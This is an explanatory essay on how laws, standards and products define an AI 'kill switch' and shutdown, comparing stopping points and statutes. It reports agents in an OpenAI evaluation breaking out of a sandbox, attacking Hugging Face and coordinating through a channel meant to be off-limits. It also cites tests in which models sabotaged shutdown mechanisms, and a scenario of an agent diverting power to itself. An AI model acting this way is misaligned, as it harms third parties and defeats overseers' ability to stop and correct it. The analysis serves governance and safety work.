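# Kill switch, guardrail, circuit breaker and escalation: the terms of AI governance and the case for shared definitions

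## What a defined term does in a law, a standard and an audit

AI governance is the rules and practices that governments, companies and other institutions use to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules are written in statutes, technical standards, contracts and company policies, whose drafters have borrowed several key terms from older fields. *Kill switch* comes from machinery, *circuit breaker* from electrical engineering by way of the stock exchange, *guardrail* from roads, and *escalation* from military and management writing. These terms are useful because they are already familiar, but the legislator who writes one into a law and the engineer who has to comply with it may understand it differently.

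A shared definition is the obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on the document that contains it and the parts of the system it has to describe.

### The parts of a running agent

The difficulty is greatest with AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools such as email, databases or payment services. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, called the existing definitions "nebulous" and did not choose among them. It selected systems by four properties instead: the agent works with little supervision, pursues broad goals over many steps, changes things outside itself, and adapts to new tasks. Some of these properties had thresholds that anyone can check. For example, the agent had to make at least three tool calls reliably on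 its own and have write access to a computer.

An agent is built around a model, a large file of numbers (the weights) that a developer has produced by training. Running the trained model is called inference. The model takes in text and produces text, and does nothing more by itself. A second piece of software, the agent program, sends the model a task and reads the output. If the output calls for an action, the agent program calls a tool, feeds the result back into the model and repeats the process until the task ends. The tools do the sending, deleting and paying. All of this runs on servers, which need electricity and a network connection.

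Different firms often control these parts. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division: a cloud company hosts the servers, a model provider controls the model, tool providers run their own services, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. The paper's worked example is a financial-compliance application with two agents, one that summarises employee records and one that looks up supporting documents. Both depend on models they do not host.

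The division of control varies by product. Staufer and colleagues describe OpenAI as controlling both the model and the program around it in ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze is a platform on which business customers configure their own agents, and it runs only OpenAI models, so no single firm can see all of the finished agent. If someone demanded that "the agent" be switched off, the customer could disable one workflow, HubSpot could suspend its platform, or OpenAI could refuse the platform's requests, each with very different side effects.

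The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, assigns roles. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, reproduces the definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, free or for payment. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that for agents the model provider has to be distinguished from the system provider, because a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone connects the model to particular tools. In the Breeze case, OpenAI would be the model provider, HubSpot the system provider and the customer, at least on a simple reading, the deployer.

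### The incident of July 2026

The question of who can stop what became public in July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for material that would help them with the test, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

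Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing its source. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its research environment on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and made this public on 21 July. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), drawing on an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack.

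In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called one of the two models involved "pre-release". It corrected this a week later, explaining that the model was an internal research prototype that had never been meant for release. The difference matters to anyone whose rules apply to models intended for market.

Proposals for an AI kill switch followed quickly. On 23 July Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, and its sponsor Ted Lieu cited the incident in support. The incident cannot have prompted the bill, because the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. In September the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Hale's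 *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reported that the British government had rejected calls for one. By late October Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

### Documents of different force

A sentence requiring that someone be able to stop an AI system has a different effect in each kind of document where it appears.

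A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state enforces it. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow interruption through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A technical standard is a specification agreed by a standards body, usually in committees of experts and firms. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages AI. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. A voluntary framework is official guidance with no penalty for ignoring it. Singapore issued one for agents in January 2026, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do whether or not they follow it. A company policy binds only the firm that adopted it, and the firm can usually rewrite it.

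Names are a poor guide to which of these something is. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* is a company policy. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US standards institute NIST launched in February 2026, is a programme of work.

A contract can make any of these texts binding between two firms. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises chief information officers to consider how they could intervene in an AI system when they negotiate with vendors, even before any law requires it. If a buyer takes that advice but writes only "the vendor shall provide a kill switch", it would be hard to say what the vendor must provide.

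An audit compares evidence about a control with a criterion. A control is a measure that the organisation says it has in place and that an auditor can test. The criterion comes from one of the documents above, and the evidence comes from records, interviews and tests. Suppose a bank's policy is that operators can halt any agent's payments within one minute. The auditor picks an agent, asks an operator to halt its payments, and checks the clock and the payment log. If the policy is only that every agent has a kill switch, the auditor must first decide what counts as a kill switch, and so writes the criterion as well as applying it.

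A clean audit shows only that a firm met the criterion it was audited against. Staufer and colleagues found some documented compliance with an outside assurance standard for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, but found references to an AI safety framework for only half. Several common assurance standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, deal mainly with information security, so a firm can comply with them fully and still have no quick way to halt an agent mid-task.

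### Reporting usage and fixing it

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. It is correct if it matches their usage, it can list as many senses as they have, and it binds nobody. A normative definition fixes what a word means for everyone subject to a particular document, which settles who has to do what. The European Commission's *Article 3* page begins its list of definitions with "For the purposes of this Regulation, the following definitions apply". A company that sells another firm's AI system under its own trademark therefore cannot escape being a provider by arguing that nobody in the trade would call it one.

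Drafters can use a normative definition to narrow a word's ordinary meaning, extend it, or mark its boundary. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, distinguishes these functions and notes that when a statute leaves a word undefined, courts in many jurisdictions fall back on its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts understand by the term. That would be awkward for *kill switch*, which ordinarily suggests what the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg, interviewed by Hall, called the "one big switch" that shuts off every machine in a factory.

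One argument against fixing meanings early is that definitions can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as computers got faster. The controls still grew steadily less effective, because the definition was precise but the number no longer tracked what the officials cared about. This seems to be a reason to choose the defining feature carefully and provide for revision, more than a reason to leave the word vague.

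Official guidance on a definition is not always binding. The European Commission has issued guidelines that break the Act's definition of "AI system" into seven elements, but the Bundesnetzagentur points out that they have no legal force. A firm that relies on them may well be right, but it is relying on the Commission's interpretation.

### Two ways for vocabulary to fail

Sometimes one term covers several mechanisms. In the Politico article on the House bill, "kill switch" first means a power of the US government to have companies shut down or slow a dangerous model. In the last paragraph it means Washington's hold over other countries through American technology, and the Secretary of State is asking diplomats to push back on talk of it. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product named "Agent Kill Switch", which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes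 as targeting the resources that agents need to keep going. None of these uses is wrong, and a foreign ministry that fears a kill switch doesn't disagree with an IT department that buys one, because they mean different things by the term.

Plainer words such as "stop" have the same problem, as OpenAI's chronology of its own response shows. On 27 June, after an earlier alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation run. After the alert of 19 July, the company stopped the active ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July it blocked the evaluation from running at all. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads involving that family of models were shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model. On 29 July it shut down one further saved version, which it had found in the meantime. A reader could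 defend at least three dates as the day OpenAI stopped the model, and if "all workloads" is taken literally, it is unclear what was left to stop on 25 July.

The opposite problem is using several terms for one mechanism. Perez cites a "stop" button in the EU AI Act, an "emergency shutdown" in a Korean statute, a "kill switch" in the title of the American bill, and a "full shutdown" in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. All four refer to some means of halting a running system. A compliance officer who searches the world's AI rules for "kill switch" will miss most of the relevant rules, and a multinational may build separate procedures where one would do. The American bill itself uses a second term in its long title, "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology".

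Only a comparison of the operative clauses can show whether the four phrases require the same thing. There are certainly fewer duties than phrases in circulation. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

Perez thinks the kill-switch vocabulary is harmful because it makes a question of authority and evidence look like a question of engineering. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial, saying, "You literally unplug a cable." They disagree less than it seems, because Vermeer has in mind a system whose location the defenders know and whose servers they control, while Perez has in mind an agent whose parts belong to several firms. A definition can require a drafter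 to specify what is to be disconnected and by whom, though it can't give that person the authority to do it.

Complaints about vocabulary are not limited to words for stopping a system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a standard taxonomy and gives "control" as one of the words that need it. Some writers use "control" for the general problem of steering AI systems, others for a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence. Auditors use it in a third sense. "Guardrail" also needs a standard definition. In the technical report, OpenAI uses it for classifiers, system prompts and review by a second model, while Politico uses it for the policies that advocacy groups want from Congress. "Escalation" in that technical report sometimes means that an intruder gains wider access rights and sometimes that an alert reaches people who can act on it. Kill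 switch, circuit breaker, guardrail and escalation are the terms whose meanings most need to be separated, because so many rules and products now rely on them.

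## Kill switch: which part of the system is stopped, and what keeps running

Operators can interrupt part of an AI agent at several points, and what keeps running depends on which point they choose. People who ask for a kill switch usually picture one control that ends everything the system is doing, but Axios reported in September 2026 that no such button exists, because powerful AI systems run across many computers at once.

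### Six places to stop an agent

Perez lists six parts of the system that can be stopped: the model, the interfaces to the agent's tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors they run on, and the power supply. To tell these apart, suppose a company has an agent pay a hundred supplier invoices. The agent has paid forty and has just issued the instruction to pay the forty-first when an accountant notices that a fraudster has changed the suppliers' bank details.

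If the model provider stops the model from producing output, the agent makes no further decisions. But the model has already sent the forty-first instruction, and the agent program may still carry it out. The company could instead cut the agent's access to the bank's payment service. This blocks direct payments, though the program may retry, switch to another tool or try a different channel, perhaps by emailing a colleague in accounts to ask her to pay. Shutting down the program's server ends that copy of the program. Someone can start another copy elsewhere, and the model stays available to its other users.

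Perez lists the model's servers separately from the model, although the provider normally controls both and the company would notice little difference between stopping one and stopping the other. Either way, the agent program keeps running, as do the tool calls it has already issued. The practical difference is probably how many customers are affected, since a provider can refuse output to a single customer, while switching off a server affects every customer whose requests it handles.

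A chip maker or a regulator could also withhold access to the processors. Export controls, the existing tool at this level, restrict who can acquire chips but don't affect chips already in use. Cutting the electricity stops everything running on that supply, but it may corrupt the logs the accountant needs to work out which invoices the agent has paid.

| Stopping point | What a stop achieves | What survives it | Who usually controls it |
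|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses that tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| Agent program's server | That copy of the program ends | The model, and the possibility of restarting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| Model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program and the tool calls it has issued | Model provider |
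| Compute hardware | The processors become unavailable | Chips already in use, if export control is the only measure | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The local equipment stops | Everything the agent has done elsewhere, though perhaps not the logs | Utility or data centre |

Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and its order is not a shutdown sequence. The July 2026 incident exposed a seventh point, the channel between agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board, through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing that store would have left every agent running but might have kept them from coordinating.

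The last column of the table assumes that the provider hosts the model. If a developer has published the weights for download, a deployer can run the model on its own machines, and the developer cannot switch it off. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and finds commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. The ratings rest on evidence from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats locally run models as a limit on their scope.

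*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the advice to just switch a system off assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. In July, Hugging Face could meet those conditions only within its own systems. It did not know where the agents were running, so it could not stop the agents themselves.

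### Why payments and messages stay where they are

None of the six stops would reverse the forty payments. Each acts on the agent or on something the agent needs, but the completed payments are already recorded at a bank, just as sent emails are already in other people's inboxes. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping. They also include orders, calendar entries and altered records, some of them in systems the deployer owns. Pending actions are a separate problem because they may still complete after the stop.

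Reversing a completed action requires a new one, such as a refund request or a correction. That often needs the cooperation of whoever received the payment or message, and it may need the same access that the stop has just cut off. Reversal is harder when the agent acts quickly. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, an agent that controls energy allocation diverts power to its own computation and shuts down a country's desalination plants. Their capacity takes days to return after the agent is halted.

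Some engineers want reversal designed in from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes whoever controls the agent's execution environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, responsible for halting the agent and reverting its effects. The report cites a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. This should work well for a database that the deployer runs, but it is much less help with the invoices because the money is now in a fraudster's account, outside any environment the deployer controls.

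### CSET's scheme: levels, owners and actions

In November 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a second way of dividing up the problem. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, defines a kill switch by its purpose, which is to let an organisation rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. The word "believe" is useful because an operator in an emergency will rarely have proof.

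The CSET scheme has levels of intervention, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has one or more owners, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An owner need not be the firm that developed the AI system or the firm the system belongs to. The actions available at each level range from narrow to broad. At the network level, an owner can block a single internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can shut down anything from one chip to an entire data centre.

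Perez starts from a running agent and asks what a halt at each point would fail to stop, while Feldgoise and colleagues start from an incident and look for the least disruptive action that will end it. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the provider may need only to block some addresses or restrict access to its API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without the deployer's knowledge may require several broader switches at once and more coordination between their owners.

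The schemes also divide the system differently. CSET treats the network as a separate level, while Perez's six points have no separate entry for it, although he mentions severing a connection as one way to halt an agent program. Each CSET level covers both narrow and broad actions, so naming a level doesn't specify how much is shut down. In the invoice example, a power cut could affect one machine or a whole building running other companies' work. CSET's levels are deliberately rough and don't correspond neatly to the technical layers of an AI system, so a contract that used them would still have to name the equipment.

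Perez's scheme is more helpful for writing a definition that shows what keeps running after a shutdown, while CSET's better shows who else the shutdown harms. CSET also says that whoever issues a shutdown order should know beforehand how someone will verify that it worked.

### Halting, pausing, suspending and retiring

Writers who agree on which part of the system a kill switch stops can still disagree about what counts as one. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025), which introduces the KILLBENCH benchmark, defines an AI kill switch narrowly, as one that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. Under this definition, a switch qualifies only if it succeeds. A switch that stopped the invoice agent after forty wrong payments would not be a kill switch, though the same device would have been one if the accountant had used it before the first wrong payment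 completed. The definition may suit an experiment, but a manufacturer could hardly certify a product against it.

Vendors tend to define the term more broadly. PointGuard AI's *Kill Switch (AI)*, a glossary entry from a security company, includes manual halts by an operator, automatic halts when risk crosses a threshold, blocks on particular tools or data sources while the agent keeps running, rollback of side effects "where possible", and notifications. By that definition, a firm that can only disconnect an agent from one database could fairly claim to have at least part of a kill switch.

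IBM uses the term more narrowly. The Singapore Consensus describes IBM's AGENTSAFE framework as a "containment ladder", on which operators first limit how often an agent can call its tools, then isolate sensitive resources, and in critical cases activate a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Blocking one data source is therefore an alternative to a kill switch in IBM's framework, whereas PointGuard AI counts it as a kind of kill switch. A buyer who compared only the headings of the two documents would miss this difference.

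The report's own term, *interruptibility*, means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Redirection matters because it lets an operator correct an agent mid-task without throwing away the whole job. In the invoice case, the accountant might want the agent to continue with suppliers whose details she has checked.

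*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause. The system suspends the agent at a checkpoint and saves its execution state, σ. Execution resumes from σ when a stated condition φ becomes true or, if the designer has set a time limit τ, when that limit runs out. With a time limit, the agent can therefore restart even if nobody has resolved the problem, which is sensible when it is waiting for a slow server but alarming when it is waiting for someone to check a bank account.

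TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that is routing transactions wrongly. The switch disables the agent and blocks all its API access until staff have restored the last known good configuration and completed their investigation. The previous mechanism, by contrast, can end after a set time. Both are temporary, so the word "pause" in a contract would not tell the buyer which one the vendor had supplied.

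Other uses of the term refer to stopping a customer's access. Salesforce's MuleSoft product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026, which it describes as giving "quick control over AI model access". *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) uses the term for a requirement that developers cut off access to their tools, and advises organisations to plan for the disruption. For a company that depends on the model, this kind of suspension is a complete shutdown, though the model's other customers may not notice it.

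Withdrawing a model goes further. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the narrowest stop it could carry out was to withdraw both models from everyone, which was much wider than the government had ordered. The withdrawal was reversible, and Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier (an automatic filter) to block the known method of bypassing the models' safeguards.

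Permanently retiring a model version or an agent takes longer than stopping it. The Singapore Consensus leaves retirement to future research, but it lists what a safe procedure for agents should cover: deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending background tasks and any subordinate agents, releasing cloud resources, and preserving evidence for auditors. These steps would take too long in an emergency, which seems a good reason to keep *kill switch* and *retirement* as separate terms.

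### Inside or outside the agent

Lee and colleagues also distinguish internal from external kill switches. An internal kill switch modifies the agent itself, through the model's weights, standing instructions, training or inference software, so it requires privileged access to the model. An external one works only through the agent's environment, such as the web pages and tool outputs it reads. Anyone who controls what the agent reads can deploy an external kill switch, including a website owner who doesn't know whose agent is visiting.

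The distinction is useful for asking who has access, but it fits Perez's stopping points badly. Cutting the power neither modifies the agent nor gives it anything to read. "External" also has nearly the opposite meaning elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that they work whatever the agent concludes. The external switches that Lee and colleagues study send a signal through that loop, which the agent has to read and comply with.

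Operators can't rely on a model to comply with a shutdown. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Perez notes that these contrived tests don't show how common such behaviour is. In more realistic and harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent problems, at roughly 16%. Agents can also be too obedient. After a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

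The model's resistance has no effect until a program executes its output. Ordinary measures against the program, such as revoking a password or closing an account, therefore work regardless of what the model writes. Ansari similarly finds that retraining a model after its release strips out the enforcement mechanisms inside it, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. A definition that requires an "external" kill switch should at least specify what the switch must be external to.

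### Chips that someone else can disable

In the hardware debate, a kill switch is a way to disable a processor remotely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists "chip kill-switches" among the controls that authorities could apply at data centres, along with limits on the connections between chips. Such a switch stops every model on the chip, dangerous or not, and is used against the chip's owner.

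In 2025 the chip designer Nvidia stated that its chips have no kill switches, meaning no mechanism for disabling them remotely. The statement does not address whether a company that runs agents on Nvidia chips can halt those agents. A data-centre operator could therefore repeat Nvidia's assurance to one customer and sell an "agent kill switch" to another without contradicting itself.

Some proposed designs replace the ordinary switch with a permission to run that must be renewed. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" for AI chips, under which a security module on each chip would stop it working unless someone periodically renewed its licence key. Mark Nitzberg described a faster version to Hall, in which each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running.

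Both designs reverse the default, so the hardware stops unless somebody acts. That protects against an official who hesitates or a command that never arrives. But a network fault could have the same effect as a deliberate shutdown, and whoever decides on renewals holds power over every user of the chip. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A law that defined a kill switch as a mechanism "activated" in an emergency might not cover such a licence.

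### A promise not to build

The loosest sense of "kill switch" dates from May 2024. In *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, Hemingway (2026) recalls headlines from that month about an "AI kill switch" that the largest AI developers had supposedly agreed on. The agreement was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. Perez groups it with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a commitment to delay or withhold a model's development or deployment.

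Lee and colleagues, citing an Associated Press report, read the same commitments as a call for mechanisms that halt AI at runtime. Perez's reading is more reliable because he compared the commitments with 39 other instruments to see what each would stop. The headline writers had described a promise about future models as a device for interrupting running ones.

A promise not to deploy a model would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were running in a test inside OpenAI. A promise to halt development covers more, but it is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical capability threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that threshold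 for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. This may well have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was over the threshold, but anyone who had read "halt" as a kill switch would have expected development to stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, uses "off switch" more broadly still. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own research paper, the term means humanity's ability to monitor and restrict AI development. This off switch would consist largely of inspectors, agreements and limits on computing power. It could stop companies that had made no promises, which the Seoul commitments cannot do.

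### Five questions for any definition

A description of a kill switch has to specify which component it stops and how broadly, for example "all tool calls by one agent" or "all inference with this model for all customers". It should also specify what keeps running.

The people with technical control over an AI system are often not the people with permission to stop it. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should hold kill switches as well as companies, so that a regulator could act against several firms at once. Past incidents suggest that the institutions able to stop a system matter at least as much as the technical means of stopping it. Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found some kind of stop in only 241. Of those, 209 were stops by companies withdrawing a system, by agencies, by courts or by providers cutting off service,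 and 32 were technical stops built into the system. Few of the incidents involved agents, so the proportions may change. A definition of a kill switch should require the system to check that a stop command comes from someone entitled to give it, because otherwise a stranger could use the switch by copying an authorised person's display name.

A requirement to stop an agent "immediately" is hard to test, and a time limit means little without a defined starting point. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start with the alert, so they don't include the time before the problem was detected. The limit also doesn't determine how long the agent's last tool call may take to finish.

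A definition of "kill switch" should distinguish restarting the agent from undoing what it did. It should also state who may approve a restart and on what evidence, or whether the system resumes when a timer runs out.

The EU AI Act requires a halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term. For the company with the invoices, a reasonable definition would be that no payment instruction is pending, the log of the forty completed payments is intact, and a member of staff can still access the company's bank account.

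## How laws and bills define a shutdown

The legal wording has other gaps besides "safe state". Lawmakers in Brussels, Seoul, Hanoi, Sacramento and Washington have all drafted clauses about halting an AI system, but they disagree about what must stop and who may demand it. Some of the clauses also let an official order a shutdown without requiring anyone to build a way to carry it out.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

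Article 14(4)(e) covers only high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must supply a system that lets human overseers intervene in its operation, or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" so that it halts in a safe state. The deployer appoints the overseers, so the staff who use the stop button work for a different firm from the one that built it. Perez points out that no public authority may use the button.

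The article sets no time limit and doesn't specify how much of the system has to halt. Suppose an employer uses a system that ranks job applicants and emails the ones it rejects. The provider could supply a button that only closes the ranking tool, or one that also cancels any unsent rejection emails. Either looks like a stop button, but the provider can't tell whether closing the tool is enough without a definition of "safe state".

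The documentation requirements are easier to enforce because it is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that a stop button is inadequate. Before selling the system, the provider must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, and the instructions for use must describe those measures to the deployer. If the documentation is missing and the provider fails to supply it, a national regulator can restrict the system or have it recalled.

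The Act does define "recall". The term covers returning a system to its provider and also "taking out of service or disabling the use" of one that deployers already have, so a regulator can use it to act against a system that is already running. A regulator that finds that a risky system doesn't comply with the Act gives the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and takes measures itself only if the operator fails to act. This process would be little use against an agent that is emptying a bank account. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, which underlie most chatbots and agents. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

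The duty to supply the stop button can also move between firms, since a company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The firm that trained the model, and may still be running it, must then give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, mainly to help the new provider show that the system conforms to the Act. Perez observes that the duty can therefore fall on the firm less able to stop the system.

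Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for the sensitive uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 113 sets the timetable, so its current version will show whether the 2026 date still applies.

### Orders to stop in Korea and Vietnam

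Korea has had a statutory term for stopping AI since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization uses "emergency shutdown", which in the official English translation means shutting down both the operation of the technology and the provision of services to others. This definition is more informative than the European wording. A company that cut off its customers but kept the system running on its own servers would apparently have done only half of what the term covers.

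The duties attached to the term are weaker. Korea's Minister of Science and ICT may include emergency shutdown in a published list of minimum protective measures and recommend that companies adopt them, but companies need not build the mechanism. The head of any central government agency may then ask a company to activate the shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. A company that had ignored the recommendation might well argue that having nothing to activate is good cause. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is set up to use it.

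Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill the gap. It lets the minister order a company to cease or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. The term had entered Korean law more than five years earlier.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must use technical measures to "rectify, temporarily suspend, or recall the system" and must notify the authorities. State agencies can require temporary suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. Perez thinks this law assigns responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law he examined, because it defines roles for both the companies and the state.

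The Vietnamese verbs are alternatives, however. A developer can rectify a fault while the system keeps running, so a serious incident need not lead to a stop unless an agency demands one. For older systems still in their transition period, the state may also request suspension or termination if it determines that they risk causing serious harm, even without an incident. The available English translation is unofficial, so it is unwise to rely on the exact difference between "suspend", "recall" and "terminate".

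### "Full shutdown" in a vetoed Californian bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained the most explicit definition. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", defined as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives of it under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in specified circumstances. Developers would have had to state in writing, in advance, when they would enact a full shutdown, and to consider the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

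An auditor could apply this definition by listing a developer's training runs, deployed models and modified versions, and checking that the developer can halt each one. The definition also covers training, which a stop button on a finished product cannot halt.

The definition covers only models the developer controls. A developer that had published a model's weights could therefore complete a "full" shutdown while thousands of copies kept running on other people's machines. The drafters probably had little choice, because no developer could comply with a duty to stop copies it cannot reach. The definition also covers only the model, so in the invoice-paying example, the developer could have completed a full shutdown while the company's own agent program went on to make the forty-first payment.

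### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The sponsor's copy of 13 July has the same long title as the introduced bill, and it matches Perez's account of that bill on the capabilities companies would need and the deadlines for appeals.

The phrase "kill switch" appears only in the bill's title. The operative clauses use "shut down", which the bill never defines, although the U.S. House of Representatives draft defines nine other terms, among them "affiliate" and "small business concern". Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to issue a rule requiring companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

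- stop inference with the technology;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

It is unclear what the last item adds. American courts generally presume that each item in a statutory list has its own meaning, so a court would look for something beyond stopping inference and cutting off users. "Shut down" might mean halting further training, switching off the servers, or ending agent programs that the company itself runs. It can hardly mean deleting the model, because a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of how the system has run). A company could argue that it has shut the technology down once it has stopped inference and closed all access. Perez notes that the list does not cover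 the servers, the processors or the power supply, and that the bill sets no order for applying the measures.

The mandatory list does not include slowing a system down; the Secretary would only have to consider requiring a graduated framework, whose measures include throttling the rate of inference, restricting a capability, suspending the technology, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The framework lists "suspending" and "shutting down" separately, and the bill defines neither. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as in SB 1047.

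The timetable makes the missing definition more of a problem. The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a covered technology are not due until 180 days. Companies could therefore be required to have a shutdown capability for three months before CISA publishes its view of what that involves. The Secretary could avoid this by defining shutdown in the rule, but the bill doesn't require a definition.

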